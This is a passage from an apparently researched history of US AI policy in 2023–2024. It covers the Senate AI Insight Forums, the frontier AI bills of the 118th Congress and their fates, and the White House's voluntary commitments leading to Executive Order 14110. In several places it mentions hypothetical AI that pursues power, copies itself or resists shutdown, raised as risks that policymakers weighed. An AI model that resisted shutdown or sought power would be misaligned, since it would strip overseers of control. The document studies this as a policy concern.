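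Biden signed his executive order two days before the third and fourth forums. Stoyanovich had worried that it would change the conversation, but she said "it did not at all", because most of the order was still at a very high level while participants were discussing concrete matters such as hiring software, facial recognition and lending. Later forums in November covered faked campaign advertisements, data privacy, legal liability and the use of copyrighted work to train models. Before the seventh forum, Young said he was "a little surprised" at how little the participants disagreed about the role of government, and he expected the sharpest divisions to be over labor.

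Rob Portman, whose catastrophic risk act had become law the previous December, returned as a guest for the ninth forum. That session, on national security, dealt mostly with competition with China, military purchasing and recruitment. Of its 21 participants, only two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union.

### The eighth forum

On the morning of 6 December, 17 people met the hosts to discuss "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer and Young led an hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led an hour on solutions. Schumer asked the guests to find new metaphors for AI, saying that it was not as harmless as electricity and, in most of its uses, not as dangerous as nuclear power. He said the goal was to consider seriously "what guardrails, if any," the government should put in place, not to cause panic.

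Then he gave each participant up to thirty seconds to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some guests found it surreal to hear talk of p(doom) in the Senate.

Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, put his p(doom) in double digits but saw little use in an exact figure, because he considered the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette both unacceptable. He gave his reasons in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), one of the statements of up to five pages that the hosts had asked participants to write beforehand. He argued that once AI matches people at a task, as it did at chess, it usually soon surpasses them, and he expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and the pursuit of power.

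The second part of his argument was that people could not reliably give a system smarter than themselves the goals they intended. Engineers design a learning procedure and feed it data, he wrote, but they do not design the resulting system and cannot explain why it behaves as it does. MIRI thought that building a smarter-than-human system before solving this problem would most likely end in human extinction. Bourgon added that present-day systems posed no existential threat.

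He asked Congress for an office with the power to license frontier AI development. In the meantime, he said, companies should test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could stop a project in a national security emergency. He also proposed a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. MIRI's demands had grown a good deal since 2016, when it praised a White House report that placed no duties on developers.

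Two of the most senior scientists present shared Bourgon's alarm. Bengio (2023) began *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* with the speed of progress, recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. He had already testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, a revised version of that testimony, he called for regulation and research spending to prevent both deliberate and unintended catastrophes.

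In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) described himself as a researcher with more than 40 years in AI who wanted all of humanity to share its benefits. At the forum he rejected Schumer's question about the probability of doom. He told Miller that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were choosing what would happen, not forecasting it like the weather.

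Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI came from companies that were building frontier models and had made plans for the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had published a policy that September under which it would hold back more capable models until its safeguards were adequate. Madry led the team that OpenAI had announced in October to assess catastrophic risks from its models, including the risk that they would help with biological and chemical weapons. Bourgon mentioned Anthropic's policy in his statement but argued that voluntary commitments could not hold with so much money at stake.

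Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was on the other side. A month earlier, he and others had written to Biden to object that the executive order might restrict open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. Andrew Ng, who runs an investment fund for AI companies, was blunter. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) described AI as a technology with many beneficial uses and "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

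Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made the most developed skeptical argument. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) considered it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God. She argued that every technological breakthrough leads some people to announce that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control. She wanted room to discuss specific risks, but did not want dogma to crowd out practical work. Asked for her p(doom), she gave no number and said it was about the same as for other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

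Physicists could answer the black-hole worry by pointing out that, for billions of years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies than any accelerator produces without destroying it. Russell's complaint about the forum was, in effect, that there is no equivalent answer for AI. He said people were entitled to doubt the risk if they knew how to control such a system, but nobody in the room claimed to know how, and many still said there was no risk. Omaar could reply that it is hard to solve a problem in advance when nobody can yet specify it, and that nobody has yet shown the problem exists.

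The participants also argued about which risks to address first. Okezue Bell, who led the youth technology group Fidutam, suggested that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into larger dangers, so action on present harms would also reduce long-term ones. Others raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which established companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that keep out smaller rivals. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea, though people in the field had been voicing it to Axios reporters before the forum.

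Russell also said that several people had given a p(doom) of zero, and that they "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter". He was a little surprised that the hosts had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it. His observation is hard to check, because the hosts published no record of the answers and Russell was a party to the argument. If he was right, people who stood to profit may have talked themselves into optimism, or people who already thought the technology was safe may have been more willing to invest in it. The known disbelievers were guests, so their views are not direct evidence of what senators thought.

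Few senators heard them. Besides the four hosts, Miller recorded only two at the eighth forum, the Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, compared with more than 65 at the first, which had the appeal of novelty and celebrity guests. Attendance had fallen long before that. The copyright forum on 29 November drew five senators besides the hosts, as did the national security forum on the afternoon of 6 December. The difference between two and five on a single day means little, and more guests and congressional staff than usual attended the morning forum. Full calendars could explain the low attendance after the first forum at least as well as doubts that the danger was real.

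### From the forums to the roadmap

After the last session, the hosts handed the work to the committees. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in," Rounds told reporters. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that Schumer wanted committees to begin writing and introducing bills in early 2024. Young, a Republican host, took the risks seriously enough to want a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. He said it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else, but that there were many gradations in between.

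The working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page document usually called the roadmap. Schumer had by then dropped the idea of one large law. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) quotes him telling an audience earlier that month, "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan". Committees would write separate bills, and he expected rules on AI in elections to be among the first.

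The senators were most specific about money. They wanted non-defense spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to close the gap until then. Some of the money they requested would have paid for work on catastrophic risk. They asked for funding for the AI Safety Institute, for staff and better computer systems at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and, as part of defense spending, for assessing how AI might add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

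On the risks themselves, they mostly asked other people to think. They urged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that could not meet industry standards. They encouraged committees to do the following:

- consider rules based on what an AI system can do, with stand-in measures where tests of its abilities are inadequate
- work out when the government should require testing before a model's release
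- define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy
- decide when a powerful system should be subject to export controls, or be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it
- consider earlier expert recommendations on AI and biological weapons

The last three items would have been remarkable in any Senate document before 2023. However, the senators named bills to pass or build on when they wrote about research, small business and the workforce, but none in their chapters on AI risks and national security. Miller and colleagues sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and put the one on AGI under further study. The only new legislation they listed under AI risks was for research and development. The hosts had given the eighth forum a milder name, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", although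 they still mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction.

The senators presented the roadmap as a list of areas where they had found consensus, and said it was not exhaustive. Lawfare noted that Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM and a guest at the first forum, had praised it as a guide to more consistent and stable regulation. Stimers, Wooten and Serafino (2024) wrote in *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* that it set the stage for legislation. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) pointed out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators neither proposed nor contemplated a comprehensive AI law like Europe's, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

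People worried about catastrophic risk were less patient. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentator who had read the whole report complained that existential risk had received "relatively minor time" in the forums. That is fair by number of sessions, since only one of the nine had the subject in its title. The Future of Life Institute feared that leaving policy to the committees could delay substantive legislation until it was too late to work. It asked instead for licenses, audits and pre-release testing for the most advanced models.

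The institute was worried about delay, and Congress had little time left to legislate. In June 2023 Schumer had promised a timeline of months, and the roadmap appeared almost eleven months later. That left the committees less than eight months, including a national election, before the 118th Congress ended and every unfinished bill expired.

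## The frontier AI bills of the 118th Congress and where each one stopped

By the time the roadmap appeared in May 2024, members of Congress had published most of their proposals on advanced AI. The strongest were only outlines, and the rest were in committee. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without a floor vote on any of them.

### A license to build advanced models

On 8 September 2023, five days before the first forum, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. It would have required companies to get a license from a new independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the oversight body could have audited them.

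The two senators also wanted companies to be liable for harm their models caused, with both the oversight body and private citizens able to sue. They proposed export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and other adversaries.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came closer than any other congressional proposal of 2023 to what Sam Altman had requested in May and what Malo Bourgon would request at the eighth forum. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, praised it at the subcommittee's hearing four days after its release. But Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn it into a bill in that Congress, so no committee could vote on it. A bill would have had to settle questions that the one-page framework left open, such as which models counted as sophisticated, how much the new body would cost and who would run it.

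Not all of the industry agreed with Microsoft. At the May hearing where Altman proposed licenses, Christina Montgomery of IBM had urged Congress to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. On that view, even simple software needs rules if it screens loan applications, while a powerful model needs none until someone puts it to a risky use. Congress never settled this disagreement, and its later bills included both approaches.

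### Hawley's attempt to pass a liability bill

Blumenthal and Hawley did introduce one piece of their program as a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, on 14 June 2023. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects internet companies from lawsuits over what other people post. The bill would have removed that protection for claims involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request.

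The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which neither sponsor sat on. Six months later the committee had not acted, and on 13 December Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take the bill from the committee and pass it immediately. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected, which blocked the request.

Their exchange, printed in the Congressional Record, *Volume 169, Number 205* (2023), is one of the few public debates between senators on an AI bill in that Congress. Hawley told the Senate about a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife and another that had encouraged a man who then killed himself. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies as they could sue any other company.

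Cruz first objected that the committee had held no hearing or markup on the bill, although it had reported 22 others. He cited as a better model a 2017 bill on sex trafficking websites, which had narrowed Section 230 after long debate in committee and passed the Senate with only two votes against. He also thought that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company would damage an industry in a race with China. By his figures, American AI startups had attracted $38 billion in investment that year, more than 14 times the Chinese total.

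A coalition also opposed the bill. Two days earlier, it had written to the Senate's leaders that the bill would "threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation", according to the text published by the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that favors limited government. The coalition also complained that the bill defined generative AI so broadly that it covered autocomplete and autocorrect (*S. 1993 Coalition Letter*, 2023, copy from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies). The signatories included the industry group Chamber of Progress, but also the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online (Akin Gump, *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230*, 2023).

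The bill's connection with catastrophic risk was indirect. Under it, if a terrorist had used a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims could have sued the developer without facing a Section 230 defense. But Hawley said that every company witness he had asked that year denied that Section 230 covered AI, and if the witnesses were right, the bill would have changed little.

### Nuclear launch, pathogens and a commission

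Three other proposals had narrower aims, and none got past its first committee.

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Ted Lieu, the Colorado Republican Ken Buck and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer introduced it in the House on 26 April 2023. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders.

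The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) cites the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review and the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its sponsors wanted Congress to make the existing policy of human control binding, so that a later administration could not quietly drop it. The House bill went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and the Senate version to Armed Services. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists five Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors for the House bill and no action after its introduction.

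In July 2023 Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on AI and biology. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the federal health department to assess whether AI, including large language models and models that anyone can download, could help someone develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons. The other bill would have required the department to prepare a strategy for responding to public health emergencies involving AI. The bills addressed catastrophic misuse more directly than anything else introduced that year, but they placed no duties on developers. Both stopped in the Senate's health committee.

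On 20 June 2023, Lieu introduced the National AI Commission Act with Buck and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, to create the commission he had proposed in his January essay. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the commission's 20 experts would review the country's approach to AI regulation, recommend any new agency it needed and develop a risk-based framework. In his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, Lieu said that Congress had to act but should be humble about how "much we as Members of Congress don't know". The House science committee received the bill that day and took no recorded action on it.

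### Two bills that cleared committee

The bills that went furthest in the Senate were closer to IBM's position than to Blumenthal and Hawley's.

On 15 November 2023 John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. As introduced, the bill set rules for AI systems according to their use. Companies deploying "high-impact" systems, which affect decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit, would have had to report regularly to the Commerce Department. Companies behind "critical-impact" systems, such as ones that run critical infrastructure, would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with federal standards. These duties would have applied to a frontier model only if someone used it for one of the listed purposes, however dangerous its other abilities.

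The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act aimed to build the government's own expertise in AI. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced it with Todd Young on 18 April 2024. It would have written the AI Safety Institute into law as a center for voluntary standards and testing, and set up testbeds with the national laboratories. The Commerce Department had created the institute without a statute, so a later administration could abolish or remake it without one. Schumer and Mike Rounds also signed on, so three of the four forum hosts sponsored the bill.

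Cantwell's committee scheduled the bill for a markup in May 2024 and then pulled it. On 31 July it approved the bill, along with Thune and Klobuchar's bill and eight others on AI. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported that most passed by voice vote with little controversy, although the committee defeated several Republican amendments, mostly along party lines. Cruz tried to strike the institute from Cantwell's bill and to bar the president from regulating AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress".

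Cantwell formally reported her bill and Thune's to the Senate on 18 December, 140 days after the markup and 16 days before the Congress ended. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), from two sites that reproduce the official record, list the bills as numbers 725 and 723 on the calendar, with no later action.

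Two House committees also approved bills on advanced AI in 2024. In May the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 3 for the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI models. In September the science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, its own version of a law for the institute, which the bill would have called a center for "advancement and reliability". House leaders did not bring either bill to the floor.

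### Romney's framework and the bill of December 2024

In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sent the forum hosts a framework for preventing "extreme" AI risks. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent, signed it with him. The framework concentrated on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and left out jobs, bias and copyright. Developers would have needed a license before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The senators offered several options for a regulator, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

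The group took eight months to produce a bill. Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as an additional sponsor. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is the nearest thing to a frontier AI statute that the 118th Congress produced. It covered a model that met all of these conditions:

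- developers trained it with more than 10^26 operations
- it was broadly capable, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- users in the United States could reach it

The Commerce Department would have gained an AI Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have set reporting procedures, reviewed covered models before their release, and drawn staff from at least eight other parts of the government, including the National Security Agency. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the office would also write a "take-home test" that developers would use to evaluate their models for extreme risks.

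Because a compute threshold can go out of date, the bill would also have required the commerce secretary to recommend to Congress, at least every two years, any changes to the definition of a covered model, based on what models could do. Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt them.

The sponsors also defined a covered data center as one able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At that theoretical maximum, it could train a model up to the 10^26-operation threshold in about 12 days. Few companies could have owned a facility that large.

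The listed dangers all come from people misusing a model or attacking through it, and do not include loss of control. The sponsors' definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A model that resisted shutdown without doing anything in those fields would have been outside the office's main purpose.

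The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted such a law, called the Romney-led bill the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The claim is reasonable if outlines such as Blumenthal and Hawley's do not count. The bill went to the Commerce Committee 15 days before all unfinished bills expired, and Romney was retiring. He and his colleagues can hardly have expected it to pass, and its practical use was as a text for the next Congress.

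### The stages compared

| Proposal | Mechanism | Last stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, April–May 2023 | Ban on federal spending for nuclear launches without human control | Introduced; in committee in both chambers |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, June 2023 | Lawsuits over generative AI without the Section 230 defense | Blocked on the Senate floor, 13 December 2023 |
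| National AI Commission Act, June 2023 | 20-member commission to recommend rules | Introduced; in House committee |
| Markey–Budd biosecurity bills, July 2023 | Federal risk assessment and response strategy | Introduced; in Senate committee |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licenses, independent oversight body, liability | Never introduced as a bill |
| Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill, November 2023 | Reports and self-certification, according to use | Reported from committee, 18 December 2024 |
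| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Licenses for models above 10^26 operations | Replaced by the December 2024 bill |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | AI Safety Institute in statute; voluntary standards | Reported from committee, 18 December 2024 |
| ENFORCE Act, May 2024 | Export controls on AI models | Approved by House committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, September 2024 | House version of the institute | Approved by House committee |
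| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Safety review office in the Commerce Department | Introduced; in Senate committee |

Bills that demanded less of frontier developers generally got further. Committees approved a voluntary standards body, rules for particular uses, and export controls, which restrict where a model may go but not how a company builds it. No committee voted on a proposal to license frontier models or review them before release, partly because Romney introduced his bill in the last days of the Congress and Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their framework as a bill. No member of Congress therefore had to vote on licensing, so the voting record cannot show how much support it had.

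A bill's official stage can also mislead. The status file for Hawley's bill lists its referral to committee as the latest action (U.S. Senate, 2023), and the attempt to pass it appears only in the record of debate. The bills by Cantwell and Thune look far more advanced, but they reached the calendar when the Senate had only a few working days left.

### More than 150 bills, and none enacted

According to a widely repeated count, members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills and enacted none of them. The total depends on whether it includes bills that only touch on AI, such as a farm bill with a paragraph on crop-monitoring software, and whether companion bills are counted separately. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 181 AI-related federal bills in 2023 alone, so "more than 150" is probably low for the full two years. Most of the bills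 dealt with subjects unrelated to frontier models, such as faked images, election advertising, worker training and the government's own use of AI.

No bill mainly about AI is known to have become law on its own in the 118th Congress. The Center for AI Policy wrote that "all AI legislative efforts failed", but this overlooks the AI provisions in the defense authorization acts.

Congress was finishing the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 on the day that Cruz blocked Hawley's bill. The act, which Biden signed on 22 December 2023, required the Pentagon to offer rewards to people who find flaws in the AI models it uses. It also set up a prize competition for detecting and labeling AI-generated media, and required a study of the weaknesses of military AI. The next year's act, signed on 23 December 2024, provided for an AI security center at the National Security Agency. It also established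 a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

That last provision gave Markey and Lieu a weaker version of what they wanted, because a statement of policy is easier to set aside than a ban on spending. The defense acts' other AI provisions dealt with the government's own AI, and neither act required private companies to disclose what their most advanced models could do.

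### Why nothing more passed

Committee jurisdiction was one obstacle. Four of the six Senate proposals that became bills or pairs of bills went to the Commerce Committee, which was also trying to write a national privacy law and, according to Axios, rescheduled its AI markup several times. Blumenthal and Hawley ran a Judiciary subcommittee and could hold hearings on AI freely, but their one AI liability bill needed another committee's consent. Jurisdiction explains the delays better than the failures, because Cantwell eventually got her bills through committee.

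Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a law firm's analysis written two weeks after the markup, called the bills' passage unlikely because the Senate was leaving for its August recess in an election year. The firm guessed that Schumer hoped to attach AI provisions to must-pass bills at the end of the year.

House Republican leaders were in no hurry to pass AI legislation. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, opposed new agencies and licensing requirements for AI, arguing that they would hinder innovation. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force of 12 members from each party, led by Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. In its report, published on 17 December 2024, three days before the House finished its legislative work for the year, the task force recommended proceeding in steps, mostly through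 existing agencies and laws.

Supporters of this approach could say that Congress did not yet understand AI and would do harm by legislating too early. Lieu gave a similar reason for proposing a commission. The Center for AI Policy said the reports kicked "the can down the road" while companies built more capable systems that nobody was required to check. Both descriptions fit, but the timing meant that the task force could only advise the next Congress.

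OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organizations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Companies disagreed about what Congress should do, and they sometimes supported legislation. Industry and civil liberties groups opposed Hawley's bill, while Microsoft praised a licensing framework that other companies disliked. Lobbying may help explain why no licensing bill reached a committee vote, since members could expect a fight over one, but it does not explain the failure of Cantwell's bill, which Axios reported that industry backed.

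The dispute over Cantwell's bill was about what an AI safety office would become. Cruz said he saw the bill as an extension of Biden and the Democrats' regulatory approach. At the July markup he proposed replacing its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. Young answered that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the bill and said he was happy to rename and edit it to meet anyone's concerns.

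Neither Young's argument nor Cruz's depended on whether catastrophic risk was real. Young had a point about the text, because nobody has to follow voluntary standards. Cruz's objection makes more sense as a prediction, since an office that writes voluntary tests for dangerous models would be the natural one to write mandatory tests later.

The bills' last chance came in the weeks after the November 2024 election, in which Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. In mid-December Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work after the election. He said his talks with Johnson were productive and continuing. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, who had objected to adding several AI measures to must-pass legislation.

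Schumer blamed Senate Republicans and spared the House speaker, whose cooperation he still needed. But Republicans did have good reason to wait. In a few weeks they would control both chambers, and their party platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Any AI law passed in December would have been a compromise with a Democratic president and Senate majority who were about to lose power.

On 17 December House leaders released a spending bill of more than 1,500 pages to keep the government open, and it included two AI measures. One was the Take It Down Act, a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar against publishing sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate had already passed it. The other limited American investment in Chinese AI. Elon Musk attacked the spending bill the next day, Donald Trump joined him, and the leaders withdrew it. Congress then passed a much shorter version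 without either measure. Neither version set rules for frontier developers or wrote the AI Safety Institute into law.

Young promised to reintroduce the institute bill in the new Congress. It would go again to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz was about to chair.

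## How the White House moved from voluntary commitments to Executive Order 14110

Biden's staff started by talking to the companies. By July 2023, two months before the first Insight Forum, they were already drafting an executive order rather than waiting to see what happened to the bills in Congress.

*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Biden's science adviser carried a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and showed him what the new AI could do. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for regulating their own industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a POLITICO profile of Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief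 of staff for policy. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a list of promises they would accept.

### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced those promises at the White House. *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Federal Register, 2023) lists Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had testified at Ted Cruz's Senate hearing on AI in 2016, among the executives there.

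The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team new models before major public releases, which means deliberately trying to find dangerous abilities and flaws. They agreed to pay significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or acquire
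- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- what a model can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether a model can make copies of itself
- societal harms, such as bias and discrimination

The fourth item bears on loss of control, because a model that can copy itself onto other computers is harder to shut down.

The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies would limit access to the weights to employees whose jobs required it and set up a program to detect insider threats. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, to publish their models' capabilities and limits, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images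 and sound. They promised to share safety information through a common forum, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.

These promises were narrow. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so no company had to go back and test GPT-4 or Claude 2. The testing promise applied to public releases, not to models that a company used only internally. No inspector checked whether companies kept their promises, and they faced no penalty for breaking them. Critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

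Eight more companies signed up on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most were better known for chips, data or business software than for frontier models, so the second round did less to control catastrophic risk than one might expect from eight new signatories. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported that executives would meet senators at the first forum the following day. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" and mentions an executive order in preparation and continued work on bipartisan legislation.

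### Why the White House chose an order

Reed led the work on both the commitments and the order, as Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* confirms. He had learned from experience not to count on Congress. In the summer of 2022, according to the POLITICO profile, Congress seemed close to passing comprehensive national privacy rules. Republicans insisted that the law override state ones, and some Democrats, especially Californians, did not want to give up a state law that Reed had helped write. The bill had failed by the end of the year. Tim Wu, who had worked on competition policy in the White House, called Reed "a legislative realist." POLITICO's reporter concluded that the failure had shifted technology policy toward the White House, which had limited powers but could use them without anyone else's agreement.

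Wake Up To Politics' *How Washington is taking on AI* goes further and dates Reed's work on an executive order to the collapse of the privacy bill. This is probably too simple. In the POLITICO account, Reed became alarmed about generative AI in the spring of 2023, when Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, told him that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. The bill's collapse more plausibly explains why Reed chose an executive order once he was alarmed.

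When the White House announced in July that it was developing an order, the main frontier AI proposals in Congress were weeks old or did not exist yet, so the decision could not have been a reaction to a stalled licensing bill. But Reed had seen gridlock on privacy, and he had reason to expect the same on AI.

In public, officials mostly talked about speed. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden believed that the government had acted too late on social media, and at the signing he said that AI would accelerate technological change "at warp speed". He did not complain about Congress, but this is weak evidence of what he expected Congress to do, because Schumer was in the room and Biden still wanted laws from him.

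Prabhakar made a different argument, aimed at people who feared that rules would give China the lead. In July she told a conference that regulation was "sort of like having brakes on a car", because a driver who can slow down can safely go faster (Fortune, 2023). In August she indicated that the White House was speeding up its work on the order.

Officials spoke most vividly about the dangers of frauds and fakes. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said that voice cloning kept him up at night. Although the White House worried about homemade biological weapons, he told POLITICO, "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". At a cabinet meeting that summer, one participant asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, but it did not.

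Reed also told reporters that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. He said Biden came away with more to worry about. The film cannot have started the policy, because it opened in July, after the work with the companies had begun, but the anecdote became the best-known story about the policy.

People outside the government also contributed to the order. Barack Obama consulted company leaders, researchers and advocates, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. RAND, whose president was now Jason Matheny, a former White House official who had written about human extinction in 2007, helped with the drafting. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a summary of POLITICO's reporting, links RAND to the order's reporting requirements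 and reports that RAND had received significant funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic AI risk. A RAND spokesperson described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. The extent of RAND's contribution is therefore disputed, but Matheny, who had long taken extinction seriously, had a channel to the drafters.

Officials did not see any of this as a replacement for legislation. The text of the July commitments said that managing AI would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". An executive order is a weak way to pay for experts in the government, gain authority over private companies, or make the policy last, which were the three reasons Zients gave in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) for wanting a law.

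Biden repeated the request at the signing. "We need Congress to act," he said (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023), and he promised to meet Schumer's bipartisan group the next day. He then called for laws to limit the personal data that companies collect and to ban advertising targeted at children, but he did not ask for licenses or mandatory tests for frontier models. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* also identifies data privacy as the legislation he wanted.

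### Eight principles and a long list of tasks

Biden reviewed the final draft with his aides on 26 October, in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70, and signed the order four days later. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with eight principles. For each principle, a later section assigns tasks, usually with a deadline counted from the date of signing.

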